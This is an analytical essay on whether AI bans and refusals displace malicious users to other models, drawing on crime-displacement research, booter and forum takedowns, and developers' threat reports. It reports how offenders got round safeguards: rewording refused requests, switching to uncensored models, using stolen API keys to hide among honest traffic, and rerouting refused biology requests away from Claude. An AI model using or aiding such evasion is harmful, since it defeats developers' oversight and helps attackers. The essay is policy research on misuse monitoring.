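Refusals and monitoring also deter different people. A refusal raises C, mostly for beginners who can't get round it. Monitoring raises p, which matters most to people with a lot to lose. Someone who asks for a fake picture on a whim has such a small G that almost any obstacle will stop them.

### How many people move

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made a particular crime harder or riskier to commit. The evaluations contained more than 570 checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, and in 27% crime also fell where the measure did not apply. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute such wider falls partly to offenders' uncertainty about how far the extra risk extends. A fraudster banned from ChatGPT might likewise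 suspect that Google watches Gemini just as closely, and give up on both.

These percentages are shares of checks, so they don't mean that a quarter of offenders moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls the results a general guide and says the reviewers only had to judge the figures "consistent with" displacement. Nearly half of the checks looked for crime in other places. Only 49 looked for a change of method, the closest equivalent to changing AI channel. Of those, 22% found displacement and 12% found a wider benefit.

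In 13 of the evaluations, Guerette and Bowers could compare the amount of crime that moved to other places with the amount prevented, and on average less moved than was prevented. However, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* warns that offenders may move to places without data or switch to offences that are hard to detect. Similarly, a banned user who installs a private model moves to a place where the developer has no data.

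Police action against "booters" is a closer parallel. These are websites that customers with little technical skill pay to knock someone offline by flooding the victim's connection with traffic. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied an international operation that some of them had helped to prepare. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five returned, typically within a day, but the new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones.

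The number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks, although the visits alone would suggest that most customers had given up. Vu and colleagues found this pattern in four sets of data, from two networks of decoy machines, a security company's alerts and the booters' own figures. They suggest that brand-new booters took over some of the business, or that customers changed services or methods. The two largest booters, which together reported more than half of all attacks, had survived the seizures.

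Even the temporary fall may not have been entirely due to the police, since two of the four datasets also show a significant dip at Christmas the year before. When the police seized 11 booters in May 2023, all of them came back and the number of attacks hardly changed.

A developer that checks only its own service after a wave of bans can't tell whether misuse has fallen overall, just as counting visits to reopened booters doesn't show whether attacks have fallen. It may also underestimate how well offenders have prepared. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a study of an earlier operation, found that one booter's replacement address had been registered six months in advance and was among the world's million most popular sites three days after the seizure.

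*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two Reddit forums: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Reddit banned r/Incels in 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in 2020. Both communities set up their own websites, and the researchers could follow some of the same people there. They estimate that daily posts fell by 55% for The_Donald and 73% for Incels, comparing the 120 days before and after the move and allowing for existing trends. These figures may exaggerate how much activity stopped, because some members may have gone to other sites or other parts of Reddit.

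### Who moves, and whether they get worse

The people who moved from Reddit had been unusually active there. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 members of The_Donald and 286 Incels who kept the same username after moving. In their last 120 days on Reddit, the matched members of The_Donald had posted 127 times on average, compared with 37 for all members. Among Incels the figures were 320 and 20. After the move, both communities had more posts per active user because casual members had dropped out. The typical matched user posted less than before.

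Drug markets show the same selection. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) found that closures by police, or by operators who ran off with the money, reduced trade only briefly. Very active users quickly moved to another market, and the closures mainly affected people who traded little. Research on ordinary crime likewise suggests that career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for another opportunity. There are exceptions. New identity checks in Sweden, for example, greatly reduced cheque fraud, with no sign that the fraudsters switched to other crimes.

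It is less clear whether people become more extreme after they move. The share of posts that software rated as severely toxic rose by about a third among the matched members of The_Donald, but the change among those of Incels was too small to distinguish from chance.

It matters to developers whether offenders were already worse before they left or became worse afterwards. If the people who leave ChatGPT were already its most dangerous users, OpenAI's old logs should contain some evidence of that. If they start asking for worse things once no model refuses, OpenAI will underestimate their current misuse if it relies on those logs.

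*Taking Down Booters* (2025), a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the Cambridge research, argues that it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of easy tools for teenagers. If AI bans had that effect, there would be less misuse overall, but committed offenders, whom developers most need to understand, would account for a larger share of the misuse that developers can't see.

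People who move do not always escape monitoring. When police seized the drug market AlphaBay, many of its customers went to a rival called Hansa, unaware that the Dutch police were watching its server. After Hansa closed too, discussion of a third market peaked within a week, which *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019) interprets as another migration.

Offenders tend to move to places and methods they already know, and for most chatbot users that means another mainstream chatbot. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of ordinary users, found that 82.4% used at least two AI models. A fraudster banned by OpenAI may therefore already have a Gemini account, where Google could still see his activity.

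### Where AI differs from booters, drug markets and forums

An offender who moves to a private model is more likely to carry on undisturbed than the older cases suggest. The police could seize a booter a second time, but nobody can shut down a model that an offender has downloaded. Someone who runs a model alone also doesn't depend on other people. The Reddit communities shrank partly because new members could no longer come across them on a popular site, and a drug market needs both buyers and sellers.

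Quality gives offenders a reason to stay with commercial models. A new booter can do the same job as the old one, whereas a model that fits on a home computer is noticeably worse than the best commercial ones. Ordinary customers will pay a lot to avoid switching. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data on OpenRouter for May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of the text at an average of $1.86 per million tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.23 for open-weight models that performed about 90% as well. But Chinese open-weight models later took most of OpenRouter's traffic, according to Technically. Offenders could also stay for a long time and then leave quickly, even if developers' rules did not change.

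The penalties differ too. Booter customers can face prosecution, and after the seizures some forum users became more afraid of arrest. Most people an AI company bans lose an account they can easily replace. So even if fear of the police persuades some booter customers to stop, a chatbot ban may not have that effect.

### What happened after restrictions on AI

The clearest change followed the surge in sexualised images from Grok in January 2026. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds that Grok posted on the social network X in nine days, up from about 312,000 in an earlier nine-day period. On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell substantially. X also introduced filters. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that around half of the Grok images in its sample from late December showed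 people in minimal clothing, and that the share had dropped below 10% by 13–14 January.

The surge in sexualised images from Grok suggests that many people will misuse AI when it is easy but won't go elsewhere when it isn't. Fortune (2026) cites a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, while five leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79. Those sites were already available, but most of Grok's users had evidently not used them on anything like this scale. The comparison is limited because some people were joining in a public craze and many of the images were milder than what the specialised sites produce.

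The fall in January is weaker evidence that people stopped, because X had blocked only one way to make these images. *Grok'd*, by CIR, a group that investigates online abuse, found that Grok's own website still made them and did not even require a login. Euronews (2026) reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. None of these sources measured the website's traffic before the filters, so we cannot tell how many people moved there from X. Anyone who did move went from posting publicly on an account to using Grok privately without one, although both services belonged to the same group of companies.

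Italy's block on ChatGPT in April 2023 allows a better comparison, but only of honest users. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who shared their work on GitHub. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians were about half as likely as expected to release a new version of their software on the first two working days of the block, but the difference then disappeared. Italians also searched more for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of the anonymity network Tor. Users apparently returned to ChatGPT through these tools. *Beyond Code* (2025), which also studied programmers under a ChatGPT ban, tested whether they had switched to other models and concluded that switching did not explain its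 results. ChatGPT had few good alternatives in 2023, so a ban today could have a different effect.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after study of people who misuse AI. MrDeepfakes, a large website for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing such images. The researchers counted weekly posts on three other sites. For each site, they estimated what would have happened without the bill and the closure by using a weighted average of its other pornographic sections. This average had closely tracked the deepfake section before the bill passed.

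On one site, the deepfake section then received about 737 more posts a week than estimated, and the request section on the message board 4chan received about 3,294 more. A third site had 103 more posts tagged as AI-generated, but no significant change in posts tagged as fakes or celebrities. The researchers conclude that the closure and the new law moved the activity without reducing it.

Displacement may not explain all of this rise. On the first site the rise began in March, before either event, when a British online safety law was also coming into force. That site gained about 111 extra active contributors a week, or some 2,600 over 23 weeks, whereas an earlier study had counted only 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes in total. The figure may count some people more than once, and some former viewers may have begun to post, but the audience also seems to have been growing. Better image generators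 could have produced the same rise, since they would have increased AI content without affecting the other pornography used for comparison. The study also measured where people shared images, not which AI model they used, so they could have kept using the same model throughout.

As with uncensored language models, a ban on image models can come after people have already downloaded copies, which can't be recalled. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found 33,804 add-ons for imitating real people on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Civitai later banned deepfakes of real people, and users reportedly moved about 5,000 such models to Hugging Face. The number moved is weak evidence of how many people stopped making deepfakes, because anyone who had already downloaded an add-on could keep using it.

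### The study that would settle it

No published study appears to have followed malicious users of language models after a ban or a stricter filter to see what they did next. A developer could run such a study as an experiment. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Users who got the filter saw 12% fewer offensive comments than those who did not, but their own behaviour did not measurably change. Comparing the two groups helped the researchers distinguish an effect of the filter from an ordinary rise or fall in activity.

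An AI developer could randomly split accounts it had caught in minor misuse, such as writing spam, into two groups. It would ban the accounts in one group and leave those in the other open while the model refused harmful requests. It could not ethically do this with people planning serious attacks, so the results would apply mainly to casual offenders.

Finding out what happens to those who disappear is harder. Other developers and cloud companies would have to check for the same people on their services, using scrambled payment details or other identifiers that don't reveal a name. Investigators would also record details from the original requests that they could monitor from outside, such as the address of a scam website. If a banned fraudster's website kept changing and no participating company could find him, he would probably have moved to a private model or gone back to working without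 AI. The style of his new text might help show which. If the website stopped changing, he might have stopped offending or started another site.

The experiment would need about 300 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 30% of the scams in the refusal group were still running at the end, compared with 20% in the banned group. It would have to run for several months, since attacks by booters had recovered after six weeks. It would also have to keep the groups from influencing each other, because banned users who complain on a forum may frighten users in the other group into leaving.

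For more serious offenders, a developer could ban them all, then randomly choose half to receive a warning about the law and send the rest the usual notice. British police tried a similar warning when they bought search advertisements saying that booters were illegal. Vu and colleagues recount that attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while they continued to rise elsewhere, but the effect faded soon after the advertisements ended. If fewer of the warned users than of the others reappeared on any participating service, and fewer of their scams kept running, the warning would have stopped some of them. If fewer reappeared but their scams continued at the same rate, the warning would mainly have led them to hide their activity.

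## What developers' threat reports show and leave out

No developer has published an experiment like this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do publish threat reports on misuse that they found and stopped on their own services. These reports describe some very serious attacks, whereas the companies should now be catching mostly minor offenders if the most dangerous ones had left. Anthropic's figures also suggest that the hackers it bans are becoming more dangerous, but the figures have several possible explanations, including one in which nobody has become more dangerous.

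### What 832 banned accounts show

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. They chose accounts on which they had enough detail to classify the user's methods with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, so the accounts are not a random sample.

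Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed, and how much damage the user did or could have done. Risk formulas usually multiply such factors, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that the score would flag someone who had built working malware but had not yet attacked anyone. A high score means that a case deserves attention, whether or not an attack was likely to succeed.

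The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Techniques that suggest the user was already inside a victim's network became more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common. Guru and colleagues conclude that more hackers are using AI and that their work is getting riskier. The percentages can't support the first claim, because they don't measure how many hackers there were in each half-year.

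The scores also don't show whether skilled people have left. A user's technical sophistication correlates only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, and the researchers write that users drifted towards riskier activities without needing more skill. If more beginners let Claude run their attacks, the scores would rise even if every expert had moved to a private model. Anthropic rates each user's sophistication, so it could compare those ratings between the two half-years, but the published analysis doesn't include that comparison.

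Most of the users wanted help with preparation. About 67% (560 accounts) used Claude to develop malware, whereas only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues infer that hackers use AI less once they have broken in. Anthropic's records would look the same if some of them instead switched to a private model at that point, when their requests would reveal the victim's name and the stolen passwords.

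### Why the accounts may look riskier

Anthropic does not say how the 832 accounts divide between the half-years, but suppose that the first had 400, of which 134 were at medium risk or higher and 266 were at low risk. The riskier share would reach 56% if dangerous misuse grew to about two and a half times its earlier level, from 134 accounts to 340, and the low-risk group stayed the same. It would also reach 56% if dangerous misuse did not grow at all and the low-risk group shrank to 105.

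The shift towards work inside victims' networks suggests that at least part of the change was real, but the users may not have changed much. The score depends on how much Claude contributed, so the same person with the same plan could score higher just because a newer model was better at carrying it out.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. This will be a bigger problem for anyone who repeats the analysis, because Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to look for the behaviour that scored highest. The accounts it bans next year will probably score higher even if users' behaviour does not change.

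It is also possible that minor offenders left or gave up. This would be the opposite of capable offenders leaving first, and it would make developers overestimate how dangerous the typical offender is. The fall in phishing fits this explanation, since phishers have little need for the best models. But the fall was small, and the analysis covers only accounts banned under the hacking rules, so it may leave out scammers whom Anthropic banned for fraud.

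Finally, the choice of accounts may have changed between the two half-years. Four fifths of the 832 users had misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, and a long programming session leaves far more to classify than a request for one email. If investigators documented serious cases more fully in the second half-year, more of those cases would have qualified for inclusion. However, the median account used 16 techniques in both half-years, and fuller records should probably have raised that number.

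| Explanation | Why riskier accounts would rise | Why phishing would fall | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change | Users ask for more help inside victims' networks | Fewer users want help with phishing | The same reviewers' ratings of random samples from both half-years |
| Better detection | New classifiers find serious cases that old ones missed | New classifiers concentrate on other activity | The old classifiers' results on the second half-year's traffic |
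| Departure of minor offenders | Low-risk users stop or go elsewhere | Phishers find free models good enough | The number of low-risk accounts that fall silent without a ban, and the models behind phishing emails that others collect |
| Choice of accounts | Investigators document serious cases more fully | Short requests leave too little to classify | Scores for all accounts banned for hacking, including those left out |

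Anthropic could most easily provide the scores for the accounts it left out, because it has already investigated and banned those users. Anthropic would find the random samples harder to provide, because it may no longer have the text of ordinary conversations from early 2025.

### Serious attackers who stayed on Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published a collection of misuse cases it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The best evidence that skilled attackers stay on monitored services is an espionage operation with a Russian-speaking member. Anthropic's findings match public reporting that links the group behind the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

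The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products recognised one of its tools, its AI agents kept altering the tool until the products stopped recognising it. The group used Claude even though Anthropic could read its plans, so it either thought Claude was worth the risk or did not expect Anthropic to notice. It may also have used a private model for work it considered more sensitive.

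Serious attacks do not always come from experts, however. Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations and searched security products for unknown flaws. Two of its operators were undergraduates. One of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. If so, a developer that keeps finding sophisticated attacks can't assume that experts are still among its users.

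Other attackers stayed on Claude but hid by using its customers' stolen keys. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist used only stolen keys and mixed the requests with the owners' normal traffic. A Russian-speaking criminal also switched to keys stolen from victims, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in the hope of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. Someone who goes to that much trouble for a better model is unlikely to switch to a weaker one that runs on their own computer.

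These cases fit the view that much hidden misuse still passes through developers' servers. But Anthropic reports only the cases it noticed, and it does not estimate how many users of stolen keys it missed.

### Why the strongest models are missing

Only one of the September cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. In the section on hacking, Anthropic says it found no malicious activity on either model and mentions safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful work.

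The exception supports this explanation. According to Anthropic, staff at Zhipu (Z.ai), the maker of GLM, tried to use Fable's answers to train their own model in hacking. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so they switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. This is unusually clear evidence of displacement, because Anthropic reports why they switched. But Zhipu's staff are well-funded AI developers, and Anthropic is accusing a competitor.

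In a similar case from biology, a researcher in a country that Anthropic does not serve spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, both in the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic believes that the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use the weaker ones. It does not claim that the researcher meant any harm. When people move to a weaker model from the same company, they get less help and the developer can still watch them. Zhipu's staff made this kind of move when they switched to Opus, but Anthropic would not normally see what they did on the other company's model.

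Timing is a simpler explanation. Anthropic released Fable for general use on 9 June 2026, so it was available for only about 12 of the roughly 39 weeks in the collection period, and Mythos was never open to the public. Investigations that began in July may not have been ready for a September report. Some attempts to misuse Fable could also have been recorded as misuse of a weaker model, because Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that passed some of Fable's requests to one.

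Or Anthropic may have missed some cases. Anyone who can get past Fable's safeguards is probably also good at avoiding detection, so the company would be most likely to miss the most important cases.

Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing how many hacking requests Fable blocked each week and what the same accounts did next. If many users switched to Opus after a refusal, the safeguards caused the switch. If hardly anyone tried to use Fable for hacking, the model may have been too new or too expensive. Anthropic can't use its own logs to rule out missed cases, because any misuse it failed to detect would be in those same logs.

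### Users who come back

Because only the banned users who return leave new records, published cases make it look as if most of them come back.

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator regained access within days and began sending more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would probably refuse. The operator also wrote a test that failed if any of those requests still reached Claude. From the platform's traffic alone, Anthropic would have seen the harmless requests but not the worrying ones, and could easily have concluded that the virologists had turned to safer work. Anthropic knew about the rerouting because the operator had used Claude to write much of the platform's code.

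Account numbers are a poor measure of how many people return, because one persistent offender looks like dozens of minor ones unless the AI developer connects the accounts. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who opened a new ChatGPT account for each conversation, made one improvement to the program, and then abandoned the account. In Anthropic's collection, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news.

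Some offenders have been found using more than one company's AI. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an influence operation exposed by Anthropic was linked to the same people as one OpenAI had stopped the year before, a link it discovered by reading Anthropic's report. In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on ChatGPT, and Anthropic then found a political campaign in Kenya that was using Claude to write batches of 50 posts meant to look like ordinary citizens' opinions. Neither case proves that a ban made anyone switch, since the people involved may have used both services all along.

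### Users who work with several models

Stop News, the Russian influence operation that OpenAI caught again in 2025, shows how using several models can distort the trends a developer sees. After its return, the operation made far fewer images with ChatGPT than before, but it was also publishing videos with an AI-generated newsreader, apparently made with another company's tools. From its own logs alone, OpenAI might have concluded that the operation had lost interest in AI imagery.

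OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that in mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators found posts online that matched the progress report but did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

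The refusal evidently did not stop the campaign, but it is unclear whether another model took over the planning or people did it themselves. Other reports by the same user mentioned 300 operators in one province and experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models running on local machines. OpenAI could not confirm these claims. It knew about them only because someone involved asked for help with the reports, so it would not see similar units that write their own.

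However, some Chinese operators still seem to prefer ChatGPT to models they could run privately. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups, probably based in China, that got round OpenAI's regional block and had ChatGPT write posts criticising American data centres and tariffs. Chinese open-weight models can also write short posts in English, and the groups could have used them without risking a ban. OpenAI says it can't determine why they chose an American model. They may have found ChatGPT's English more natural or been used to it.

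Some users build a system with a commercial model and then run it on a private one. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to design a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so the ban ended Claude's role in the design but did not affect the surveillance. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets and also connected it to a self-hosted model. In both cases Anthropic could study how the user built the system, but not how anyone used it afterwards.

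Other people reach Claude without choosing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, wanted surveillance footage analysed to see whether a person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of forwarding some customers' requests. Both companies compete with Anthropic, which therefore has an interest in publicising such accusations. If the accusations are true, some of the people Anthropic can see had deliberately chosen a Chinese service, so it would be wrong to count them as offenders who prefer Claude.

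### How a case gets into a report

OpenAI and Anthropic warn that their published cases are not representative. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. OpenAI called its 2025 cases from China a selection and a "limited snapshot", and had earlier described itself as "only one part" of a wider picture. If this year's report contains more espionage cases than last year's, the company chose to publish more of them, but espionage itself may be no more common.

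A developer's choice of which cases to publish can depend on their subject as well as their seriousness. The June 2026 campaign about data centres got almost no attention from real people, and OpenAI gave it the lowest rating on a six-point scale of impact. But it targeted facilities that OpenAI depends on, and a related network of accounts spread false claims about ChatGPT's security, so OpenAI had a commercial as well as a public reason to publish the case. It might not have reported a campaign of the same size about an unrelated subject, such as fishing rights.

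Developers seldom say how much misuse they found in total, but one of OpenAI's estimates gives a rough idea of how much goes unpublished. In an October 2025 report, OpenAI said that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as people used it for scams. If both figures count uses in the same way, scammers were using ChatGPT at least several hundred thousand times a month. The report describes only a handful of scam operations. OpenAI does not explain how it made the estimate, which presumably includes only scams that it could recognise.

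Anthropic came closer to a proper survey when it searched 30 days of activity linked to research institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search started from a defined group and period instead of a striking case, it could show that worrying projects were a minority. It covered only activity that Anthropic could link to those institutions, so it left out researchers who hid where they worked.

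Two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September collection came to light through outside tips, one from OpenAI and one from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner. Anthropic's own monitoring may not have flagged those accounts before the tips arrived. These two cases can't be used to estimate a general miss rate, because outsiders report only the operations they notice.

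### When the developer sees only the paperwork

Even when a developer catches an operation, it may see only a minor part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute whose Russian promoters used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts. They did not use it for the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet. Someone who looked only at the number of requests to ChatGPT would have seen a small operation that wrote promotional posts.

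The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 was much more successful. OpenAI rated its impact five out of six, the highest rating it had given any operation it had stopped. Yet KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and fake material was a minority of the work. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI as saying that some content that reached established news outlets did not come from its models.

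Those internal reports let OpenAI learn about activities that never involved ChatGPT, such as tricking Peruvian schools into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. They were also unreliable. According to CNA, the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI could corroborate some of their claims but not all. If it had believed everything in the reports, it would have overestimated what the operation achieved, even though it saw only part of what the operation did.

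Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, told KIOS that the operators had used AI as a shortcut and that this helped get them caught. A more disciplined group could run the same campaign but write its own reports, or have a private model write them. OpenAI might then see only a few translated posts, or nothing.

Google has a wider view than the other two companies because it also investigates break-ins for victims. Its threat reports of February and May 2026 covered cases of commercial models being misused, such as Xanthorox and the China-linked group that pooled accounts. In November it could also report its suspicions about UNC6508's open-weight model, which Gemini's logs would not have revealed. But these are individual cases, so they can't show how often attackers use an open-weight model instead of a commercial one.

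## Which models turn up in attacks examined from outside

Investigators without access to developers' logs can sometimes identify which model an attacker used, usually because the attacker was careless with his own files. Their findings can be compared with what each of the three views predicts. The first predicts commercial models used through ordinary accounts, the second predicts open-weight models in the more skilled attacks, and the third predicts commercial models used under other people's names.

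### One intruder's files

In 2026 the owner of a hacked server found that the intruder was using it to attack other organisations, and copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes the contents, which included records of break-ins at 14 or more companies and more than 1,000 sessions with AI agents, with the intruder's prompts and the models' reasoning. The intruder mostly used Claude Opus 4.5, through Claude Code, and made limited use of OpenAI's Codex.

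The attacker needed little skill. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he often gave Claude vague instructions and let it find the weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. It isn't clear from the logs whether he made any money. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name.

He looks like a typical beginner on a mainstream service, except that he had stolen the Claude installation from a programmer who used it for website design. He broke into the programmer's server on 2 February 2026 and two weeks later copied the whole installation to a machine he controlled. He also had other stolen copies of Claude. Anthropic therefore received his requests mixed with an honest customer's work, as the third view predicts. The requests presumably included his CV, so he could be identified from the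 text but not from the account.

Only ten requests drew a warning for breaking the rules, nine from Claude and one from Codex. That is less than one warning per hundred sessions, and the intruder got past most of them by rewording the request. But OALABS could see only the warnings that the software showed to the user. Anthropic also runs checks in the background, which would leave no trace in the intruder's files, so OALABS couldn't tell from those files whether Anthropic had noticed him.

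OALABS thinks the attacker could probably have done the same with a less restrictive model such as Kimi. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, suggests that even Qwen 3.6, which can run on the user's own machine, could have done it. Neither tested this. If they are right, he didn't stay with Claude for the quality of its answers. He had little to gain by leaving, because he paid nothing for Claude, it seldom refused, and a ban would have affected someone else's account.

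### VoidLink

More skilled people also expose their files by accident. In January 2026 Check Point Research disclosed VoidLink, malware for Linux, the operating system most servers use. It was so well engineered that the researchers first thought a team had spent several months on it. Files its creator had exposed showed that one person had produced over 88,000 lines of code in under a week, using the paid version of a coding tool from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

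VoidLink's creator was an expert and chose a commercial service, which counts against a simple version of the view that capable offenders leave monitored channels. ByteDance could presumably have seen the requests. Check Point does not name the model behind the tool. If another company supplied the model, that company would have seen only traffic from ByteDance.

The finished program had given no sign that AI was involved. Malware samples are therefore poor evidence of which models offenders use, even though investigators have far more samples than exposed chat logs. Check Point advises analysts to assume that AI helped to write any new malware, which may be sensible for defenders but doesn't identify the model. AI also makes it harder to link attacks to each other. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), analysts say that hackers increasingly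 build new software for each target, so one offender can look like several.

As Check Point notes, capable developers also leave few traces in forums. An equally skilled person who used a private model and protected their files could be missing from forum studies, AI developers' logs and outside investigations.

### Logs that many hackers left behind

Cisco Talos, the research group of a company that sells security products, collected a large number of exposed logs and published *Keep going bro, you've got this* in August 2026. According to Axios' summary, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers of all skill levels used "mostly closed AI models". Some also appeared to be using accounts and keys stolen from companies.

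The way Talos collected its evidence favours that result. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that cloud-based AI tools leave logs of prompts on the user's machine, and gives Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini as examples, all commercial products. A search for such logs will mostly find users of commercial products. Talos does not count cases by model, and most of its case studies don't name the model. Talos also had trouble telling some of the hackers from honest security testers.

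However, the logs contain an example of displacement that a developer could not have recognised from its own records. A Spanish-speaking operator wanted to find flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model objected. After spending a lot of time trying to persuade it, the operator switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. The operator's AI agent later copied the database of one app, with over 1,300 users. If the first model ran on its developer's servers, that developer would have seen some refusals and then no further requests, and might have counted this as a success for its safeguards.

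Another user in the Talos collection, who knew little about programming, was building a tool to knock websites offline. The model gave him a basic version before it began to refuse, and he kept arguing with the same model after that. The two cases fit the idea that refusals drive away people who can set up an alternative and only slow down the rest, but two people are too few to establish it.

A break-in at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in early 2026 also involved commercial models. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) describes the investigation by Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems. The attacker had no experience with industrial equipment. One of the models identified the utility's control system without being asked to look for it and recommended attacking it, but the attack failed.

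### Attack software that calls a model while it runs

Some attack software sends requests to a language model during the attack. Investigators who obtain a copy of the software and its settings can see which model the attacker chose, even if the model's developer keeps no logs.

The main example in late 2026 was ARTEX, a program that tests the security of networks with little human help. A Chinese engineer published it in July for authorised testing and withdrew it in October after hackers had used it in real attacks, but copies remained in circulation. ARTEX has no model of its own and works with many. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November, says that Chinese models are the most common on copies that attackers control, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate. It attributes this to their balance of ability and low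 cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as security testing.

This is nearly the opposite of what Talos found. The ARTEX evidence doesn't share Talos's bias towards commercial tools, since the program can record a DeepSeek model in its settings as easily as Claude. But it has a different bias, because ARTEX comes from China, several of the known attackers appear to be Chinese, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells access there. These attackers might use DeepSeek for the same reasons as any other Chinese programmer. Some hackers may also have changed models between the two sets of evidence, since Talos published its study in early August and the FBI dates the first attacks with ARTEX to that month.

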